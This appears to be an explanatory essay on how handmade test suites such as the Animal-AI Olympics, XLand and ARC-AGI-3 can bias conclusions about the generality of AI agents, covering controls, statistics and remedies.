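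## Animal-AI: hidden tests written by people who did not train the agents

The XLand team wrote the handmade tasks for its own agent, so the same people decided how to train and test it. In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition, a separate group of AI researchers, psychologists and philosophers wrote the tests and kept them secret while 60 teams spent four months training agents for them. The best entries could fetch food in an open space and choose between visible rewards. But no entry passed more than about a quarter of the tests with hidden food, or a tenth of those that required tools.

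### How the competition worked

The tests come from comparative psychology, which studies how different species think and behave. Psychologists cannot ask a crow what it knows, so they put food where the crow should be able to get it only by using a particular skill. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) gives three conditions for a good experiment. Apart from the skill under study, the task should require only basic abilities that the animal certainly has. The animal should fail if it lacks the skill. The experimenter should remove any other cue that leads to the food, such as its smell.

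In the virtual version, the agent is a ball in a fenced arena 40 times as wide as itself. It can turn and move forwards and backwards. It sees through a single camera and senses its own speed. Green and yellow balls are food, while touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the attempt. The arena can also contain walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable boxes. The agent passes a test if it collects enough reward within a time limit.

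The organisers gave entrants the arena and objects and let them build any training levels they liked. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winner, Denys Makoviichuk, designed training arenas by hand and randomised some of their values. Makoviichuk then watched the agent's behaviour and adjusted the arenas, the learning algorithm or the reward. For example, adding a small reward for moving upwards made the agent look for ramps.

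The competition therefore compared combinations of an algorithm and a set of practice levels. Beyret and colleagues showed how much the practice levels matter by training two agents with the same algorithm. One practised in random mazes with a two-by-two layout, and the other practised in arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls.

| Test maze | Agent trained in 2 × 2 mazes | Agent trained among random walls |
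|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 99% | 64% |
| 3 × 3 | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

The first agent's lead shrinks as the mazes become less like the ones it practised in, but it never falls behind. On the familiar maze, the choice of practice levels alone made a difference of 35 percentage points, so a good competition result is not necessarily due to a good algorithm.

### Results by category

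The final testbed has 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions, for a total of 900 tests. Crosby and colleagues divide them into 12 categories. They also wrote a simple baseline agent by hand, which adds up the colours in the left and right halves of its view, then steers towards food and away from red. The last column below averages only the entries that passed more tests overall than this agent.

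| Category | Tests | Hand-coded agent | Best entry | Average entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 162 | 57% | 76% | 61% |
| Y-shaped mazes with two visible options | 69 | 73% | 88% | 76% |
| Detours around a barrier | 45 | 0% | 31% | 18% |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7% | 52% | 31% |
| Working out where food must be by elimination | 27 | 0% | 26% | 14% |
| Waiting for a better reward | 30 | 32% | 50% | 29% |
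| Support and gravity | 27 | 41% | 44% | 31% |
| Object permanence | 90 | 0% | 26% | 8% |
| Choosing the larger number of rewards | 90 | 41% | 50% | 41% |
| Tool use | 126 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Changed colours and unexpected situations | 90 | 27% | 54% | 35% |
| Acting while the lights go out | 90 | 29% | 58% | 41% |

The hand-coded agent's scores make the other columns easier to interpret. It cannot count, yet it passes 41% of the tests that involve comparing numbers, presumably because more food fills more of its view. The trained agents also average 41%, so their score is not evidence that they can count. The hand-coded agent scores zero on detours, elimination and object permanence, so heading for visible food is not enough to pass those tests.

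The trained agents did worse than the hand-coded one on support and gravity. Crosby and colleagues watched them and found that many failed to recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. The low score is partly due to poor perception, so it is weaker evidence of how well the agents understand gravity.

### Fifty-two children and 30 agents

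Beyret and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people scored close to 100% on the tests, but they reported no experiment. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) tested 52 children aged six to ten in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*. After practice rounds, the children played 40 of the tasks online, four from each of the testbed's ten levels. They had twice as long per task as the agents, to allow for slower reactions.

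On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the 30 agents earned 34%. The children did significantly better on eight of the ten levels. The exceptions were the first two, which involve fetching food and choosing between visible rewards. The two strongest agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, each earned about 49% and outscored roughly a fifth of the children.

At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so none was impossible for a person. XLand's developers published no such check for the handmade tasks that their agent failed. The children and the agents were also both new to the Animal-AI tasks. In contrast, the people and the Adaptive Agent were compared on probes that DeepMind had used to choose the agent's settings.

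The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers collected some data from 107 children, but only 59 finished all 40 tasks, and those who found the game hard may have been more likely to give up. On the other hand, the researchers also removed any child or agent that failed two of the first four tasks, which excluded far more agents than children. The study found no clear effect of age, but its table of age groups seems to contain copying errors. Six- and eight-year-olds have exactly the same mean, median and standard deviation, and the figures for seven- and ten-year-olds are almost identical.

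The children did badly on two tasks in which the player must move a large hook to drag food out of a red zone. In real life, babies can solve similar string-pulling problems at about 42 weeks. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the virtual version is harder because the hook is too big to see all at once and the player cannot pull. A virtual task that looks like a well-known experiment can therefore require different skills.

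Results on single tasks were also misleading. In one test of waiting for a better reward, ironbar succeeded and Trrrrr failed. In another, where the lights went out at intervals, the results were reversed. Either task alone would have suggested that only one agent had self-control.

### Finding hidden food

Like OpenAI's Object Counting test, 90 of the Animal-AI tests target object permanence. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), which describes a later version of the software, gives a simple test of object permanence. The program holds the agent still while food, in the form of a green ball, drops behind a wall. It then releases the agent, which has to go behind the wall to get the food.

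An agent could pass this test in several ways without knowing that the food still exists. Ruling out each shortcut requires a different control, a version of the task in which that shortcut fails.

| Shortcut | Control version |
|---|---|
| Wander around until food appears | Make the agent choose between platforms that it can leave but not climb back onto |
| Always go to the same side | Mirror the arena in half of the tests |
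| Go behind any wall | Add a second wall that is too small to hide the food |
| Start walking while the food is visible and keep going | Hold the agent still until the food has disappeared |
| Go to the place where the food was last visible | Let the food roll on out of sight and stop somewhere else |

Crosby and colleagues describe the one-way platforms and the wall that is too small. The mirrored arena and the rolling food are based on the same reasoning, applied to the other two shortcuts.

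Repeating each version guards against lucky guesses. If the food is behind one of three walls and the agent gets one choice, a random guess will be right a third of the time. The chance of guessing right in at least eight of ten tests is only about 0.3%.

Failures need controls too, because an agent may know that the food is behind the wall but be unable to climb the ramp that leads to it. The experimenter can test for this by leaving the food visible at the end of the same route. If the agent gets the visible food but not the hidden food, poor memory is one remaining explanation, which the experimenter can test by varying how long the food stays hidden.

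Ironbar had the best score on object permanence, 23 out of 90, and the top ten teams averaged 9%, according to the Animal-AI Olympics results page. On one of these tasks, food dropped into a hole and Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of searching for it. It may have done this because Makoviichuk had given it a small reward for moving upwards during training, which helped with some other tests.

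Later work made the controls more systematic. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that the software's library contains more than 12,000 object-permanence tasks. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares two learning algorithms with children, agents that act at random, and agents that follow simple hand-coded rules, using three kinds of object-permanence task and a range of controls. The rule-following agents are useful for checking the test, because if one of them passes, the test has failed to exclude that agent's shortcut.

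### Inferring a skill from many results

Even with good controls, most tests require several skills at once, so an average score doesn't show why an agent failed. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) describe each test by its features, such as the distance to the food, then estimate the skill levels that best explain an agent's passes and failures. They took the features for the competition from an earlier analysis by Ryan Burnell and others.

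In a made-up example, two agents each pass two of four tests.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Large food, nearby | Pass | Pass |
| Small food, nearby | Pass | Fail |
| Large food, far away | Fail | Pass |
| Small food, far away | Fail | Fail |

Both score 50%, but A seems to be bad at travelling and B at seeing small things. If the next test has large food at the far end of the arena, A will probably fail and B will probably pass. Four results could be due to luck, so the method uses many more and gives each estimate a margin of error.

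Without its terms for random noise and a preference for left or right, the model for such tests is roughly:

```
P(pass) = σ(navigation skill − distance) × σ(visual skill − smallness)

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

The function σ turns the difference between a skill and a demand into a probability. An agent with a navigation skill of 3 has an 88% chance of reaching food at distance 1, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88, but a 12% chance at distance 5. The model multiplies the two probabilities because good vision cannot make up for poor navigation.

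Burden and colleagues applied the full model to the results of 68 agents on 69 simple tests from the competition. One agent, Juohmaru, passed 54% of the tests and failed more often as the food got smaller or further away, so the model could explain its results fairly well in terms of skill. Another, sparklemotion, passed 36%, but which tests it passed had little to do with these features. They also held out a fifth of the tests, repeating this 15 times with different tests. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tests, the model predicted the held-out results better than the agent's average score did.

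Nobody knows the true skills of the competition's agents, so the researchers used 30 simulated agents to check the method on object permanence. One team invented the agents' skills and generated their test results. A second team, which did not know those skills, tried to infer them from the results and described about 75% of the agents correctly. This team was especially good at identifying agents that had object permanence but failed because of another weakness, such as poor navigation.

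The method did not detect agents that imitated object permanence by going to where they had last seen the food. It was also wrong about an agent that reliably found food hidden in cups but passed only 10% of the other hidden-food tests. The model had no feature for the type of task, and the cup tasks were the only hidden-food tasks without platforms, so it rated the agent as lacking object permanence and having trouble with platforms. Even with a statistical method to combine the results of many tests, someone has to think of each shortcut, include tests that expose it and record the feature that sets those tests apart.

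### How secrecy wears out

Outsiders wrote the tests, so entrants could not choose tasks that suited their agents or leave out those their agents failed. The tests were also secret, so entrants could not train on the exact tests. But teams could see on a private server how many tests each submitted agent had passed, so they could submit several agents and develop whichever scored best. If luck typically moved a score up or down by ten tests, the best of 20 equally good submissions would score about 19 tests above their true average.

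The general content of the tests was not secret either. Beyret and colleagues described ten categories of skill while the competition was still running, and many of the animal experiments behind the tests are famous, so a team could have trained its agent on its own Y-shaped mazes. Entrants did not have to disclose their training levels, so outsiders cannot tell how new any test was to an agent. The XLand researchers could at least compare their test tasks with the generator's rules.

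After the competition, the organisers published all 900 tests. Crosby and colleagues acknowledge that the tests could then no longer serve as hidden tests, and say they were preparing a new secret set. Researchers still use the published tasks. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) compares large language models with the children and the competition's agents on the same 40 tasks. By then the tests had been public for about four years, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

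Outside authors also bring their own view of which skills matter. The Animal-AI tests cover physical and spatial problems that a single animal solves for food, so they do not measure how an agent deals with others. The test designers argue that AI lacks the common sense of animals, so they have a reason to look for tasks that agents will fail. The order of the levels also reflects human judgement. The study with children calls the divisions "somewhat arbitrary and anthropocentric", and the agents struggled particularly with levels 3 and 6, which were supposed to be easier than several later ones.

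### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of handmade games, also uses hidden levels, although most systems tested on it are language models rather than agents trained in generated worlds. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's goal by playing. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are for tests that the organisers run themselves, and another 55 are for a competition. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so a system that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as a first-time human player gets 25%.

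The leading AI systems scored below 1% at the March 2026 release, but later systems have done better. Some of the improvement can come from how developers set up a model. *DiG-bench* (2026) cites a post OpenAI published in July about tripling its scores by enabling two settings. Hiding the games prevents a model from practising on them, but it does not determine which settings a fair comparison should allow.

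## How the choice of probes shapes the conclusion about generality

The XLand agent earned some reward on 36 of its 42 handmade tasks, while even the best Animal-AI entries failed most of the tests involving tools or hidden food. This doesn't show that the XLand agent is more general, because the two sets of tests differ in who wrote them, how closely they resemble the agents' training, and what an agent has to do to pass. The table compares the main cases on these differences.

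| Case | Authors | Tests | Distance from training | What counts as success | Controls | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and seek | Agent's developers | 5 | Same objects, new goals | Better learning after fine-tuning | Two other starting networks | All five tests |
| XLand | Agent's developers | 42 | From close variants to situations the generator cannot produce | Any reward at all | Easier or harder versions of some tasks | Pass or fail for every task, scores for a selection |
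| Adaptive Agent | Agent's developers | 58 | Mostly familiar types of rule, some very rare situations | Reward relative to a fine-tuned agent | Paired versions, human players | All 30 single-player probes, 2 of the 28 others |
| PAIRED's mazes | Training method's developers | 6 | Mostly layouts that random placement almost never produces | Reaching the goal | Rival training methods | Success rates by maze |
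| Kinetix | Agent's developers | 74 | Within the generator's range, but often rare | Touching the target and nothing red | Random actions, rival training methods | Success rates by level |
| CoinRun | Outside researchers | 1 main change, plus variants | The generator never moves the coin | Which place the agent goes to | Invisible coin, permeable wall | Counts of what the agents did |
| Cultural transmission | Agent's developers | Several worlds | New worlds of a familiar type | No pass mark | Expert present, half present or absent | Transmission scores, some single episodes |
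| Animal-AI | Outside researchers | 900 | Depends on each entrant's training | Enough reward within a time limit | Altered versions, hand-coded agent, children | Pass rates by category |

In six of these eight cases, the developers of the agent or training method also wrote the tests. In the other two, outsiders wrote tests that exposed serious failures. Developers may favour tasks that suit their agents, but outsiders have motives too, since researchers writing about goal misgeneralisation need an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

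In psychology, construct validity is how well a test measures the skill it is named after. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI testing, reports that poor construct validity is especially troublesome when a test is presented as measuring general abilities. A claim of generality covers many skills, including some that nobody tested, so it depends heavily on the choice of tests.

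### One agent, several averages

If a suite of tests covers n skills, an agent's average score is:

average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the agent's score on the tasks that need a given skill, and w is the share of the suite devoted to that skill. The shares depend entirely on whoever wrote the suite.

XLand's results show how much the shares matter. Six of the 42 tasks involve building a route or guiding another player, and the agent passed one of them. It passed 35 of the other 36. Keeping those two pass rates fixed and changing only the mix of tasks gives very different results:

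| Share of building and guiding tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 14%, as in XLand | 86% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 25% |

The calculation is based on a rough guess that any extra tasks would be about as hard as the existing six. None of these mixes is the correct one, because nobody has established what share of a general agent's tasks should involve ramps.

Stooke and colleagues published a real example of the same effect. Their agent averaged 65% of the maximum reward on all 42 handmade tasks but only 39% on the tasks they chose for fine-tuning. They do not give a reason for the choice, although picking tasks with room for improvement would make sense in such an experiment. If they chose 12 tasks, the agent must have averaged about 75% on the remaining 30:

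(42 × 65% − 12 × 39%) / 30 ≈ 75%

A reader who saw only the fine-tuning experiment would think much less of the agent than one who saw only the overall average.

The mix of test tasks can also determine which of two training methods looks better. Suppose method A solves 90% of short mazes and 10% of long ones, while method B solves 70% and 50%. A has the higher average if more than two-thirds of the test mazes are short, and B does if fewer are. The ranking is independent of the mix only when one method does better on every kind of maze.

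On their sampled tasks, Stooke and colleagues count one agent as better than another only if it scores at least as well at every percentile from the lowest to the median, and strictly better at one or more. Unlike an average, this rule prevents an agent from making up for total failures with excellent scores elsewhere. On a handmade suite, the result would still depend on the author's choice of tasks, because that choice determines the percentiles as well as the average.

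### What 42 passes out of 42 would prove

Suppose the XLand agent had passed all 42 tasks. If a program had drawn them at random from a large population of tasks, the result would limit how often the agent fails in that population. An agent with a failure rate of p passes 42 random tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^42. Setting this probability to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 0.069

One could then say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on at most about 7% of the tasks in the population. With the actual 36 passes, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 5% to 29%.

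Neither calculation is valid for handmade tasks, because both require that tasks be chosen independently of how well the agent does on them. For example, an agent might be able to do only 500 of a population of 1,000 tasks, all of which involve moving itself or an object. An author who thinks mainly of such tasks could write 42 of them in good faith and find that the agent passes them all, although it fails half of the population. Writing more tasks would not help if the author kept thinking of the same kinds.

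Even if the probes were sampled at random, similar tasks would give weaker evidence of a low failure rate than independent ones. The Adaptive Agent's 30 single-player probes come from about 19 distinct ideas. Passing 30 independent random tasks would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 9.5%, but passing 19 would show only that it is at most 14.6%.

Random selection of test items is rare in AI testing generally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 43% used new items written by hand, only 17% used any random sampling, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Drawing general conclusions from a chosen set of items poses the same problem when testing agents in generated worlds.

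### Skills that are missing from a suite

Some gaps in a test suite come from the environment. In the original XLand, the reward at each step depends only on the current state of the world, so a designer can reward an agent for being near a cube but cannot directly reward it for visiting a sphere and then the cube. The rules in XLand 2.0 make such tasks possible, because a rule can create the cube when the agent reaches the sphere.

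XLand 2.0 also has a new gap, since its designers dropped all goals about floors, which King of the Hill and Make Follow both depend on. A designer can approximate King of the Hill by putting an immovable object on top of a hill and rewarding the agent for standing near it. This kind of bias is easy to document because the environment's rules show which goals are excluded.

Bias from what the task writers could imagine is harder to check. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* credits six people with writing tasks, and at least three of them also worked on the agent or its training curriculum. The team describes its probes as situations that are "particularly intuitive to humans". This makes the results easier to interpret, but the probes may miss failures in situations too odd for people to think of, or successes on tasks that people find unnatural. Such a bias could make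 AdA look better or worse than it is, but nobody has measured it.

Authors who reuse existing problems can also inherit other people's choices. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score would not predict how it copes with larger numbers. Similarly, some of Kinetix's handmade levels recreate standard problems, which may have become standard partly because learning algorithms could make progress on them. In that case, the suite would contain too few problems that earlier agents could not learn.

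Adding more tests does not necessarily fill the gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to a list of capabilities from the EU's AI Act. Hallucination and reliable performance made up almost 93% of the relevant coverage. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage.

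Repeating the same tests does not fill the gaps in what they cover. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure. Running XLand's 42 tasks another thousand times would make each result more precise, but still only three of the tasks would involve guiding another player.

### What counts as a pass

XLand counts a task as passed if the agent earns any reward at all, which is a clear source of bias. A stricter criterion could lower the pass rate, but Stooke and colleagues did not publish the return on every task, so readers can only calculate limits on the effect.

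The agent's total return over the 42 tasks was 585 × 42 = 24,570. Suppose m tasks earned at least half the maximum, or 450. The other tasks it passed must have earned less than 450 each, and the six it failed earned nothing, so:

900m + 450(36 − m) > 24,570, which means m ≥ 19

With a pass mark of 450, the agent would have passed between 19 and 36 tasks (45% to 86%). Even that pass mark would be too strict for competitive tasks such as Capture the Cube, where an excellent agent may not reach 450.

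Designers can at least exclude tasks that an agent would pass by doing nothing, as Matthews and colleagues do in Kinetix's random training set. Doing the same with XLand's handmade tasks would remove four, leaving 32 passes out of 38, or 84%. The pass rate would hardly change, so these easy passes do not explain the agent's good result.

Some tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing are worth keeping. In Don't Act, one of the Adaptive Agent's probes, the agent earns a reward from the start and loses it if it touches either of the two objects in the world. The probe tests whether the agent can refrain from acting, but passing shows restraint only if the agent normally handles objects.

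### Results and tasks that readers do not see

The abstract of the XLand paper gives hide and seek, capture the flag and tag as examples of good performance but mentions none of the failures. One chart tracks the agent's progress on only six of the 42 handmade tasks, and the detailed comparison between generations also covers only a selection. Stooke and colleagues do list all 42 outcomes, so a careful reader can check these selections against the full results. The Adaptive Agent paper leaves out most of its two-player results, so outside readers can't tell how far the published ones favour the agent.

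Researchers can also remove tasks that they consider impossible. In XLand's sampled test set, the agent scored on 95% of tasks before such tasks were removed and on 100% afterward. The handmade suite kept all six tasks that the agent failed. Excluding the three guiding tasks among them would have raised the suite's pass rate from 86% to 92%.

Designers may also discard draft tasks before publication, sometimes for good reasons such as a bug in the level. Suppose a team drafts 60 tasks and its agent fails 24 of them. The team looks into the failures, decides that 18 of those tasks are broken, and removes them. Readers would then see 36 passes out of 42, exactly as in XLand, although the agent passed only 60% of the drafts. There is no evidence that this happened in XLand, but readers cannot rule it out from a list of finished tasks.

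A fair way to remove broken tasks would be to check all 60 drafts by the same standard, including those the agent passed. A bug can make a task too easy as well as impossible, and a team that investigates only failures will miss the tasks that are too easy.

### Reuse during development

A suite also becomes less independent if researchers use it to make decisions about the agent. The Adaptive Agent's developers, for example, chose its training settings partly by its median probe score. A setting that improves a few middling probes could therefore be chosen even if it does nothing for the hardest ones.

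Matthews and colleagues used results on Kinetix's handmade levels to support their choice of settings, although their main agents never trained on those levels.

In XLand, the handmade tasks seem to have been more separate from agent development. Stooke and colleagues chose the best agent of each generation by its results on a validation set of generated tasks. They also charted the average return on the handmade tasks across generations, so those scores could have influenced other decisions, but nothing in the paper indicates that they did.

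### The defence of probes as diagnosis

Designers can reply to these objections that probes are meant to find out what an agent can and cannot do, and why, which does not require a representative sample. One failure on a solvable task refutes the claim that an agent can handle every solvable task, however the author chose the task. Moving the coin in CoinRun was an extremely selective test, but it still refuted the idea that the agents had learned to pursue the coin. Similarly, a repeatable success refutes the claim that an agent can never do something, as long as the author has ruled out shortcuts.

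This defence is right about what a single result can show, and it fits Stooke and colleagues' stated purpose for their probes, which is to "clarify the limits of generality of our agents". Whether it works for a particular paper depends on that paper's conclusions.

XLand mostly limits its conclusion to the probe tasks, describing behaviours that "appear to generalise to many out-of-distribution probe tasks". The average return of 585 is harder to justify as a diagnosis because it does not identify any particular strength or weakness.

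The claims in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* go further. A caption describes AdA as adapting to unseen handmade tasks "as effectively and efficiently as humans", although the human comparison relies on the median of 30 chosen probes. The paper's conclusion also lists tool use among the kinds of adaptation AdA shows. Yet AdA never solved Spacer Tool, the only single-player probe whose description asks the player to use an object as a tool. The team may mean something broader by tool use. But if probes are meant to refute claims, the team should at least have qualified this claim after AdA failed the most relevant probe.

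Matthews and colleagues interpret their agent's rising success rate on the handmade levels as a sign that it is learning a general policy. This inference is reasonable up to a point, since the levels are varied and new to the agent. But it uses a handmade suite to estimate general ability, and defenders of such suites say they are not meant for that.

### Possible remedies

One easy remedy is for designers to write down, before running a probe, what an agent with the skill should do and what an agent without it should do. In XRPS Counter Yellow Sphere, the obvious prediction is that a skilled agent will pick up the purple sphere. The XLand agent passed by stealing the yellow sphere instead, so it would have failed by this standard. Written predictions would not correct an unbalanced choice of tasks. Researchers should still report surprises such as box surfing, but readers would know that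 they were surprises.

A second improvement would be to publish the result of every task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of item-level results makes validity problems worse. Readers who disagree with the authors' mix of tasks can use per-task scores to calculate their own average. XLand's ticks and crosses allow this for pass rates but not for returns. Bean and colleagues also recommend that authors measure the parts of a compound ability separately and acknowledge what their benchmark leaves out. A complete record of probes would include discarded drafts and why they were discarded.

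Researchers can also measure how far the probes are from the training tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares the two on features such as the number of rules. The comparison shows roughly whether the probes are more complicated, but it averages each feature over the whole set, so it does not show how unusual any one probe is.

A count of features can also miss what makes a task new. Push, Don't Lift has only two hidden rules, which penalize lifting things. Moving the coin in CoinRun barely changes the level, but it changes which goal earns the reward. It may be more informative to write a simple program that follows the agent's usual habits and score it on the probe. Animal-AI did this with a hand-coded agent that heads straight for visible food.

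A program could also search for tasks that an agent fails, which would reduce the influence of the author's preferences, but it would need to exclude impossible tasks. Stooke and colleagues considered judging agents by their worst score, but noted that this would not show progress if any task were impossible or extremely hard. The worst-case tests in curriculum research avoid impossible tasks by using only solvable levels. But a search cannot find failures in situations that the generator excludes, such as the room with the missing path. Automated search would work best alongside handmade probes, with a program finding failures and a person writing new tasks to test what those failures have in common.

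None of these remedies checks whether a probe tests the skill it is named after. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks this for 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. Benchmarks for the same skill should rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different skills do. The accuracy score from BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so it may be measuring reasoning.

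The same method could show whether a probe for object permanence ranks agents more the way other memory tests do or more the way navigation tests do, but it requires results from many agents. Animal-AI has them because dozens of teams entered its competition, whereas XLand's list of 42 outcomes covers a single agent. Researchers who can train only one agent could compare versions saved during its training. However, those versions probably behave alike in many ways, and most skills improve together as training goes on, so even unrelated probes would tend to rank them in the same order.
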